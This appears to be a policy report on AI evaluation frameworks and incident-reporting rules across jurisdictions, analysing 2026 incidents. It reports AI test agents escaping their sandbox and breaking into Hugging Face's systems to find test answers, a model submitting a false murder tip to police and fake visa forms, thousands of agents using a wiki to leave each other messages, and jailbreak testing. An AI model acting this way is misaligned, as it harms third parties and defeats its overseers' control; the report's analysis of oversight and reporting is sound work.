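The UK's AI Security Institute mainly tests safety. Schwab and colleagues report that it measures models' capabilities, tries to get around their safeguards, and runs human uplift tests. It has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit. Companies can legally decline to take part, and they don't have to change a model that gets a bad result.

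In an early test in November 2024, the British and American institutes jointly examined an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* reports that testers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, to obtain answers that the safeguards should have blocked. The institutes could tell Anthropic about the problem, but neither had the regulatory power to order a fix.

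The British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, has 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. They include protecting data and models, checking suppliers, testing before release and monitoring the system in use. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a European standard, EN 304 223.

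The code and the standard are both voluntary. Under EU law, a European standard creates a presumption of compliance with a particular law only after the European Commission lists it for that law. A British company that ignores the code must still protect personal data under data protection law, and a regulator might compare its precautions with the code after a breach.

### Japan

Japan has both a general AI law and an official evaluation guide, but the law doesn't require anyone to use the guide. Parliament passed the AI promotion act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Much of the act encourages AI research and use. It set up an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and requires a national plan for AI.

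The act requires companies to cooperate with government policy on AI but contains no penalties. The government can study cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance. The government must also prepare guidelines in line with international norms. However, the act does not name the evaluation guide that Japan's AI Safety Institute had first published in September 2024.

The guide covers both safety and security. It lists ten things for evaluators to consider, including toxic output, misinformation, high-risk uses, privacy, robustness and security. An evaluator could use it to plan tests of the hospital's model, but a developer faces no fine for ignoring it.

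According to Digital Watch, many of the institute's members, including some leaders, work there part-time while keeping their jobs in industry. This probably helps the institute write practical advice, but it would be awkward for a regulator that had to punish its members' employers.

A framework has more force when a government makes it a condition of purchase. Schwab and colleagues describe a 2026 guideline under which suppliers of generative AI to the Japanese government must complete check sheets on testing. Officials verify the system before release and again after a major model update. A supplier that refuses could lose the contract, but the guideline doesn't apply to a company that sells only to private hospitals.

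Even guidance without penalties can be hard to refuse in Japan. An expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers for national security, which did not name its target although everyone knew who it was. This pressure may work well on Japanese companies that deal with a ministry every week, but a foreign AI developer with few staff in Japan may be less responsive.

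### Singapore

Singapore has published some of the most practical testing material of any government, but companies don't have to use any of it. AI Verify combines a testing framework with software tools and covers 11 principles, including safety, security, robustness and human oversight. Companies use it to check their own claims about a system, and there is no official pass mark.

The 2025 version of AI Verify also includes a provision on assessing mass-casualty weapon risks before a model is released. It is the only such provision Schwab and colleagues found outside the EU.

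The Cyber Security Agency's Guidelines on Securing AI Systems, published in October 2024, cover security from planning to disposal. They are also voluntary, but Singapore's Cybersecurity Act allows the commissioner to issue codes that owners of critical systems must follow. If a hospital's systems were on the critical list, the commissioner could probably make parts of the guidelines binding on the hospital without a new statute. The commissioner could not do the same with most of AI Verify, because the act is about cybersecurity.

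A company that ignores both documents might lose customers who want to see test results, but it faces no penalty. Singapore's government proposed going further in its 2024 framework for generative AI, with a baseline set of required safety tests and, eventually, a system for accrediting testers. Schwab and colleagues find only one firm commitment among Singapore's plans, which is that the government will test frontier models itself.

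### How rarely the law requires a test

The UK, Japan and Singapore are typical of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied. They found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI in 16 of those jurisdictions. The categories below overlap because one provision can have several features.

| Feature | Provisions out of 136 |
|---|---|
| Relies on or allows self-assessment | 90 |
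| Allows an independent third party to do the evaluation | 30 |
| Gives the job to a national authority | 30 |
| Creates an institution, programme or toolkit without requiring any test | 23 |
| Names safety testing | 21 |
| Is in binding law | 6 |
| Names testing of whether people can stop or override a system | 4 |
| Names human uplift testing | 2 |

Two-thirds of the provisions let organisations assess themselves. Independent checks are more common where governments have borrowed them from older kinds of regulation. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates advises financial firms to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Such reviews are a standard precaution with any supplier.

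Only four of the six binding provisions require someone to carry out an evaluation. One covers checks that the EU's AI Office does itself, and another covers audits of AI in Brazil's courts. The other two, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Basic Act, apply to the company that built the model.

Article 30 is by far the weaker of the two. It directs providers of high-impact AI to try to get their systems verified or certified in advance, so a provider that tried and failed has probably complied. This may be why the researchers still treat the EU as the only jurisdiction with a binding evaluation duty for developers. Article 30 also directs state bodies to give priority to verified products, which could be a stronger incentive for a company that sells to public hospitals.

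Tests of human control are especially rare, appearing in only four provisions. Three are in the AI assessment framework of New South Wales, an Australian state, and the fourth is in India's AI guidelines. The New South Wales framework covers whether people can shut a system down without resistance and whether the system shows signs of deception or self-preservation. The framework is mandatory for state agencies but not for private companies.

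Even when an instrument names a test, it usually doesn't define what counts as a failure. A company told to do "safety testing" could ask its drug-dosing model ten easy questions and report that it had done the testing.

### The case for voluntary frameworks

Supporters of voluntary frameworks can point out that the tests are not ready to be written into law. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to get results that apply much beyond the settings in which researchers tested the model. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, adds that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to systems of several agents. If a legislature wrote today's tests into a statute, developers might train their models to pass them, and the law could be out of date within a year.

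Voluntary testing may also give evaluators better access. Developers have given the American centre unreleased models with the safeguards removed. A company that expected to be fined for a bad result would have reason to hand over as little as possible.

A voluntary framework may be the only realistic choice for smaller countries. A large developer could leave a small market to avoid a compulsory test, but a company that wants to test its product can already download Singapore's tools. Schwab and colleagues also cite the argument that voluntary commitments can become firmer over time, as companies adopt the same tests and customers begin to expect them.

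### The case against voluntary frameworks

The main objection is that a company can avoid the test, or take it and ignore the result. Of the 11 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues found to have an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on what it finds. The companies most likely to avoid testing may also have the most to hide. Canada has a voluntary code for advanced AI, but an expert told the researchers that it has little influence because the major developers haven't signed it.

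Paying for outside evaluators doesn't fully solve this problem. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. But NPR reports that without uniform rules, such evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. For example, an evaluator that depends on a developer for access may hesitate to publish a damaging result.

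A framework that isn't tied to a law is worse if it is also secret, but secrecy is a separate problem. Singapore's frameworks and the American framework for testing models' hacking abilities are all voluntary, but Singapore's are public, so anyone can criticise the tests, while the American one is unpublished. De Mooy wants published thresholds, fixed timelines, clear outcomes and someone to hold accountable, all of which a voluntary framework could have.

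The critics have the better argument about the most dangerous models. Current tests are too weak for a statute to set a pass mark, but that doesn't justify making testing optional. A legislature can require developers to test their models and send the results to an authority, while leaving the method to a technical document that experts update. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and the Code of Practice work together in roughly this way.

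The argument about access is stronger, at least in countries where officials depend on goodwill. The AI Office can demand access to a model, and few developers would give up the EU market to avoid granting it. Singapore has much less leverage over a foreign developer. But it could start with its own purchases, as Japan has done, and require AI Verify results from anyone who wants to sell a dosing model to a public hospital.

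## Following two AI incidents through the reporting rules

Tests miss some problems and can themselves go wrong, so some laws require organisations to report incidents to an authority. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. The same month, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Most security laws are relevant to the first incident, but hardly any reporting rule covers the second.

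### A break-in and a false tip

OpenAI had switched off some of its models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could hack. The agents being tested left their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own five days later.

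Anthropic was having its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. The model's instructions did not rule out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The website marked the tip as spam, so detectives never received it. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October.

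### The deadlines

The table gives the reporting deadlines in the current texts. These deadlines generally start when the organisation learns of the incident, and each law has its own definition of what is serious enough to report.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | In force in July 2026? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | The affected organisation, to its national cybersecurity authority or response team | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | Yes, where national law had adopted it | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover for essential entities |
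| Cyber Resilience Act | The product's manufacturer, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or a month after the fuller notice if the report concerns a severe incident | No, began on 11 September 2026 | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The developer, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Yes, but with fines only since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
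| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it, to the AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Yes, for signatories | None of its own |
| SB 53 | The developer, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
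| RAISE Act | The developer, to New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No, begins on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures | The network operator, usually to the provincial internet regulator | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure; final report within 30 days of dealing with the incident | Yes | 10 million yuan in the worst cases |

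The EU AI Act has separate deadlines for high-risk systems, such as ten days after a death, but these will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### The breach under security law

NIS2 puts the duty to report on the organisation whose services suffer the incident, so it would fall on Hugging Face, not OpenAI. An intrusion into a company's live systems is plainly an incident, but Hugging Face would have to report it only if it was significant, meaning that it caused or could have caused severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that it was still unclear whether the intruders had taken customer data.

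It is also uncertain which country's rules applied. Hugging Face is an American company with a large office in Paris, and it probably counts as a cloud provider. France missed the October 2024 deadline for putting NIS2 into national law, so a lawyer would have to check what was in force there on the day of the breach. The agents also moved through OpenAI's research network, so OpenAI could have had its own duty to report, but only if this threatened its services or harmed others seriously enough.

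The Cyber Resilience Act required no report in July. If the same incident happened now and the agents exploited a flaw in a product on the EU market, the product's manufacturer might have to give a first warning within 24 hours. The Act requires this only when a "malicious actor" has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. Hugging Face had given no permission. But the legislators were presumably thinking of human criminals and spies, and it's debatable whether an AI agent trying to pass a test is malicious, or whether its developer is when nobody there intended the attack.

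China has the shortest deadlines, but they cover operators of networks in China, and OpenAI does not offer its models there. The operator of a Chinese platform would have to report a similar attack within hours only if the attack were fairly large. The official thresholds include a leak of more than a million people's personal information and a direct loss of over 5 million yuan (about US$700,000).

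### The breach under AI safety law

The AI Act requires the developer to report, which is more useful here because only OpenAI knew what its agents had been doing. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment, but does not mention hacking. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, explicitly includes serious cybersecurity breaches. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

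The models in the test included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The prototype adds to the uncertainty because lawyers dispute how far the Act applies before a model goes on the market. An incident involving only a prototype would be a harder case.

European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI met the Code's five-day limit if it connected its agents to the breach only after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, and if an informal briefing counts as a report.

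Outsiders cannot check when the five days began. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the unusual activity, and the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the company noticed irregular behaviour as early as May. The outside researchers OpenAI gave access to agreed not to examine how well it had investigated the problem. A deadline that runs from discovery is hard to enforce when the company is the main source of evidence about what it knew.

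### Why California's law did not apply

SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of them require actual harm, at minimum bodily injury, and the breach injured nobody. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to produce it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

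Arnold and Llerena consider each part of this definition. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means of solving the task. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. (KQED reads the exception more broadly, as excluding this kind of evaluation.) The last part is the hardest to satisfy, because a breach with limited financial damage falls far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses.

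California's officials reached the same conclusion. A deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but it applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

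Arnold and Llerena say that even when an incident is reportable, the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. They also see the definition as circular, because officials often need the details of an incident to judge whether it involved deception or a higher risk of catastrophe, and the report is meant to supply those details. They would prefer to require reports of anything that would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected security failure.

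### The false tip under the same laws

The false tip came through the website's form for receiving messages. The police found no unauthorised access to their systems and no compromised data, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

This removes the basis for a report under security law. NIS2 would not have applied to an American police department anyway, and it excludes public bodies that carry out law enforcement in Europe. No product had a flaw for a manufacturer to report under the Cyber Resilience Act. China's rules did not apply for the same reason as before, and a spam message would be far below their thresholds.

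The AI safety laws probably don't require a report either. The tip killed or injured nobody and caused none of the harms that make an incident serious under the EU AI Act. SB 53's rule on deception doesn't apply because it covers models that mislead their developer, and this model misled the police. Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so it is unclear whether it passes the compute thresholds in either law.

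If detectives had believed the tip, they might have questioned or arrested an innocent person. In Europe, a wrongful arrest might count as a violation of fundamental rights. If it did, and the model posed systemic risk, the developer would have 15 days to report it under the Code. SB 53 would probably still not apply unless somebody was hurt.

The two-month delay most annoyed the police, who called it "unacceptable". A duty to check the records of tests that involve real websites would have done more to shorten it than a faster deadline. Anthropic did not know about the tip for 72 days, and even a 24-hour deadline would not have solved that, because it starts only when the company finds out. The nine days that followed were too long for most of the European deadlines but would have met California's.

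### Near misses and repeated small events

A spam filter turned the Philadelphia tip into a near miss. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 and the EU AI Act in which Gomez and colleagues found that neither law requires companies to report near misses. Neither law has a way to add up related incidents that are too small to report separately, either.

In May and August, an Anthropic test model submitted a total of 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that the department processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems. Each application was a minor nuisance, but together with the false tip they show a pattern of models in tests sending false information to public bodies. No law in the table would have brought all these cases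 to the attention of the same official.

A more extreme example comes from a German wiki for software developers. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that four researchers found 3,103 agents had made 14,666 changes to the site between May and July. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the wiki to store results and leave messages for each other, though a single such edit would look like ordinary spam.

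OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report about the wiki. But it filed no formal report on another incident, involving the software service RubyGems, the Commission confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv notes that the AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. Developers therefore have to judge this first themselves, and one company can reasonably report an event that another would not.

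Some existing rules come close to filling these gaps:

- NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act let organisations report near misses, but only voluntarily.
- A 2024 EU regulation under NIS2 makes cloud providers and some other digital firms combine incidents that have the same cause and occur at least twice in six months. They count only if the combined direct financial loss is more than €500,000 or 5 per cent of turnover, whichever is lower. Twenty false visa forms would cost almost nothing.
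- In California, large developers send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, usually every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A summary could mention a near miss, but a developer that made no assessment has nothing to summarise.

The main objection to collecting reports of small incidents is their number. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites one account that puts recent cases of misbehaving models in the tens of thousands. An office that received a report of each case within 24 hours would soon stop reading them. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies combine and anonymise their incidents in periodic reports, and give fast notice only of the worst. This seems a good answer, because small incidents are useful mostly for the patterns they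 reveal together.

Public disclosure also helps other developers find their own problems. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, in incidents going back to April. Without a public example, it might have started the review later.

### What regulators did in Europe

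The AI Office gained its enforcement powers less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. By mid-October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

Victims of an incident have little part in this process. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the Office's three reporting channels. The public complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties on general-purpose models. A second channel does, but only from companies that build products on the model. The third is for whistleblowers with inside knowledge. A company hacked by someone else's agents could write to the Office, but it could not file a formal complaint unless it also built products on the model involved.

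### What American officials did

State attorneys general relied on older laws. Fifteen of them asked OpenAI on 3 August to preserve its records, saying it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes. Dempsey reports that Alabama issued a subpoena later that month and California issued another on 30 September. These investigations can produce far more detail than an incident report under SB 53, but they begin after an incident has become public.

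California has also started to revise its approach. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill on independent organisations that assess AI systems and another that creates a register of AI auditors. In November, he published proposals to require reports of more kinds of incident and to let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes these proposals, which the legislature would have to pass into law.

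The federal government made the strongest statement but had the least legal backing for it. After Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 9 October, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, said that notifying the government and repairing the damage was "not optional" for AI companies. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not explain how officials would enforce this or what the penalties would be. The statement referred to a memorandum of understanding that the companies had signed in September, which President Trump has called "morally binding".

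The declaration may still work, because ignoring it would be risky when the government has already used export controls against one developer. But it sets no deadline beyond "immediately" and no threshold for reporting, so a company could not tell whether to report a single false tip or only a break-in.

The task force is now designing a reporting system that should give the government early warning of breaches and other problems. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's first official meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which ends in mid-February 2027. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

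## Why governments use cybersecurity law for AI risks

When a new AI risk looks urgent, governments often turn to cybersecurity laws and agencies, even if the harm could happen without an attacker. They do this less often than some surveys suggest, because those surveys counted general computer laws as AI safety laws. There are at least five possible reasons: cybersecurity agencies already existed, breaches are easier to prove than unsafe behaviour, most countries have no leading AI developer to regulate, "security" attracts political support that "safety" does not, and AI models have become much better at hacking.

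### Agencies and powers that already existed

An existing agency has staff, a budget and companies it already oversees, so a government can give it a new task quickly. Four in five of the public bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped existed before they took on a role in governing AI. The study's totals imply that nearly 60 per cent of these older bodies have enforcement powers, compared with only four of the 31 bodies that governments designed for AI, one of which exists only in a Kenyan bill.

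When Italy had to name authorities to enforce the EU's AI Act, its 2025 AI law chose two existing agencies. The digital agency, AgID, supervises the organisations that certify AI systems. The national cybersecurity agency, ACN, supervises most of the systems and can inspect and fine companies. The AI Act covers more than security, so once its rules on high-risk systems apply, ACN's inspectors will have to check whether a system is accurate enough as well as whether it is secure. They will probably find security easier to judge, because the agency has more experience with it.

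India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, already expected organisations to report certain cyber incidents within six hours. Its guidelines now include attacks that use AI to exploit software flaws among those incidents, so India did not have to set up a new reporting channel.

Governments reuse existing agencies because it is convenient, but this does not explain why they would choose cybersecurity agencies, since they have many other regulators to choose from. Schwab and colleagues found 97 provisions on general-purpose AI in sector-specific rules. Financial services had 21, digital services 17 and criminal law 12, while cybersecurity had only five, all of them French. This count probably understates the role of cybersecurity agencies, because it excludes general AI guidance from the cybersecurity category, even when a cybersecurity agency wrote it.

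Guo and Zhang argue more broadly that a country's institutions shape how its officials understand the threat from AI. They looked for the terms in official texts most strongly linked to other well-connected terms. In EU texts, these terms concern product certification, such as "conformity assessment". In American texts they name fields such as education, employment and finance, and in Chinese texts they concern generated content and its labelling. None of these topics is mainly about cybersecurity. The word patterns fit a simple account in which the EU treats AI as a product because it has long certified products, and China treats AI as online content because it has long controlled content, but they can't prove that institutions caused the policies.

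### Breaches are easier to define and prove

Suppose someone breaks into a hospital's AI dosing system. An investigator can compare the access log with the list of authorised staff, and a single login by an outsider is enough to show a breach. Now suppose nobody broke in, but the model recommended three dangerous doses in 10,000 answers. A regulator would want to know how dangerous each dose was, whether the doctor had described the patient correctly, and how often doctors make the same mistakes without the model. Someone would also have to decide whether three in 10,000 is too many.

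Rules on loss of control show how far governments are from an agreed definition. Schwab and colleagues found four approaches to it:

- ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people;
- the framework for state agencies in New South Wales covers limits on self-replication and switches that can stop a system in real time;
- India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions;
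- the EU's Code of Practice sets out when a developer must not proceed.

None of the 127 prohibitions in the study sets a threshold for how capable a model must be before the prohibition applies.

This explanation accounts well for laws that require incident reports, because a company needs to know what to report. It is less convincing as a reason not to regulate unsafe behaviour at all. Medicines regulators decide how much risk of side effects is acceptable, and China's standard for chatbots sets pass rates for their answers. Agencies can also adapt an existing definition. Israel's authority on money laundering has told financial bodies to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. Breaches can be hard to investigate too. When Hugging Face announced its July 2026 breach, it did not know whose AI agents had caused it.

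The claim that breaches are easier to insure has the least evidence. *The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026), published by the University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, is a checklist that governments can use to assess how ready they are for AI-related cyber risks. Its 59 indicators include whether organisations can buy insurance against attacks that use AI and against the compromise of AI systems. That makes insurance a goal for governments, but it doesn't show that insurers find such losses easy to cover. Cyberattacks are hard to insure because one software flaw can expose thousands of customers at once. Hospitals, by contrast, have long insured themselves against medical mistakes that involve no attacker.

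### Countries without a leading developer

A government can inspect a hospital or a power station on its own territory, but it has much less control over how a foreign company trains a model. Vilas Dhar, who runs the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, writes in a foreword to the survey by Adams and colleagues that countries in the Global South lack bargaining power, rather than imagination or legal skill, because they depend on technologies they cannot yet replace. In another foreword, Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme writes that most governments deal with AI mainly through the systems they buy and use.

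The content of national rules supports this explanation. In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions on uses of AI are more common than prohibitions on capabilities. They are also stronger, since about half are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the prohibitions on capabilities. The researchers conclude that these governments have already concentrated on deployment, as Leicht recommends.

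But a rule on the use of AI need not be a cybersecurity rule. In the EU, Brazil, Britain and Taiwan, nearly all the prohibitions deal with manipulation, children's safety or human rights. Governments without a local developer find it harder to regulate training, so they have more reason to regulate how hospitals, banks and online platforms use AI. They still have to decide whether those rules should address security, discrimination or the accuracy of medical advice.

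This explanation fits the United States and China even less well. Both have leading developers that they can regulate directly, yet the US government used export controls to restrict two models, and China bases much of its AI regulation on its Cybersecurity Law.

The EU and South Korea are also exceptions, because they have put duties on developers without hosting any of the leading ones. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would do the same, although none has passed. One expert told Schwab and colleagues that academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the Chilean government's text at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill. Domestic opposition can therefore be an obstacle to such laws, as well as a lack of bargaining power with foreign companies.

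### Renaming the safety institutes

Name changes at government AI institutes are some evidence that "security" is easier to defend politically than "safety". Britain and the United States removed the word "safety" from the names of their institutes in 2025, and Canada has since done the same.

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, days after an AI summit in Paris ended. GIGA (2025), a paper from a German research institute, reports that 62 countries signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI but that Britain and the United States declined.

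The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explains that the name "AI Security Institute" reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also hoped the change would help AI grow the economy. Fortune (2025) found this very similar to the American government's warnings against being too risk-averse.

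Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. The institute gained a new team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office. But most of the risks on Kyle's list are also AI safety risks in the broad sense, because a model could contribute to them without anyone breaking into it. In a later statement, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle also accepted that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from misuse. The new name therefore seems to have changed how the government described the institute more than what the institute does.

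The American change was more openly political. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced a "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose name includes neither "safety" nor "security". Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security", but promised that AI systems would remain secure to national security standards.

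Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the institute's main role appeared to be "more or less the same". Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, also wrote that its core mission was continuing, with support from both parties. Paulo Carvao (2025), however, saw the new name as a sign of a move away from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

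A year later, in June 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, bringing back the word "security". The bill would authorise $20 million a year, double the maximum Congress had provided for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Zoe Lofgren, a senior Democrat, would have supported a larger sum. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, the committee's Republican chairman linked the bill to protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

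This is decent evidence that security can unite American politicians, though MacKenzie's account suggests that the centre had supporters in both parties before anyone proposed the new name. Politics explains the names of institutes better than it explains laws. Many of the cybersecurity laws that now affect AI are older than the argument about "safety", and the British and American bodies can't impose duties on developers under any name. A government can also drop "safety" without choosing "security", as Canada did when it named its institute after measurement, evaluation and science. The choice hardly arises in China, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

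### AI and cyberattacks in 2026

The danger also changed. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed how good its models had become at finding software flaws, and official agencies warned about AI-assisted attacks. A break-in at Hugging Face followed in July.

Cybersecurity law suits this kind of danger well. If a model can find a flaw in the software that holds a hospital's patient records, an attacker could use the model to steal the records, but a defender could use it to find and repair the flaw first. The outcome depends mostly on who acts faster. Laws such as NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act already require organisations to manage security risks and manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities, and those duties apply whether a person or a model found the flaw. A government can enforce them against a local hospital or software company even if the model's developer is abroad.

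Governments responded through security channels. The White House ordered a test of models' hacking abilities, and British financial authorities issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Lutnick had invited the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the American testing centre. According to TechRadar, the White House task force on AI, whose subjects include cybersecurity and biosecurity, is under the Director of National Intelligence.

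In its July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI, the European Commission committed to fund an EU capacity to evaluate AI, including its cybersecurity, by 2027. Schwab and colleagues see this as part of a pattern in which governments first build the means to test AI and postpone any duty on developers. The plan could help the AI Office check models better under the existing AI Act, but this commitment adds no obligations for companies.

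The rise in AI-assisted hacking explains much of what governments did in 2026, but not what they did earlier. Parliaments passed most of the cybersecurity laws in the February 2025 index before AI models were much use to hackers. Lawmakers have not responded to AI-assisted hacking by banning offensive cyber capabilities, at least in the laws Schwab and colleagues sampled. The sample excluded national security law, which might contain such a ban.

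### What security law can enforce now

The main argument for using security law is that it addresses harm that is already happening and officials can enforce it today. The argument is strongest where an agency supervises the organisations at risk. Schwab and colleagues explain that a bank which ignores its regulator's advice on AI should expect the regulator to raise the matter at their next meeting, even if the advice is not legally binding. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance could lose its licence.

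Supporters can also argue that existing regulators keep up with technology better than a parliament can. An expert on Chilean regulation told the researchers this, while accepting that relying on regulators makes the rules less democratic. The expert cited Chile's consumer agency, which recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. This example supports using existing agencies in general, but it does not favor cybersecurity agencies in particular.

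Reusing an old rule is faster than passing a new one, but the agency also keeps the old rule's limits. Even a serious AI failure, such as the hospital's fatal dose, may trigger none of the reused reporting rules if it exposes no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment. For attacks that use AI, supporters of reusing old rules have the better argument, because those attacks meet the old definitions and new legislation would take years.

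### Loss of control and harm to people

Critics object that security law leaves out the risk of people losing control of an AI system. The GCSCC checklist gives this criticism some support. It defines core cybersecurity risks by their effect on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems, and lists broader risks that governments might also consider, such as disinformation, deepfakes and the large-scale exploitation of data. Neither set of examples includes loss of control, although the checklist does advise governments to review their cybercrime laws with the accountability of autonomous systems in mind.

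Politicians who favour security bodies reply that those bodies can cover loss of control too. Kyle told Parliament that the British institute would be critical to understanding risks from the models themselves. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the House bill, cited "the loss of control at OpenAI" and the hacking of Hugging Face as reasons to fund the American centre. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he thinks the centre will need nearly $100 million a year.

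The reply is convincing about what an institute can study, but less convincing about what security law requires. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, so the loss of control was also a security breach. But an agent could ignore a command to stop while staying inside its developer's network and damaging nothing. A testing institute might discover this behaviour if the developer gave it access. A law that applies only to unauthorised access or interrupted services would probably not cover it, even though the same behaviour could be catastrophic in a more capable system.

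Other critics, including Adams and colleagues, care more about the people AI harms in ordinary life, for example through surveillance. Opp similarly argues that trust and safety also depend on whether institutions can prevent, find and remedy the harm AI does in public life.

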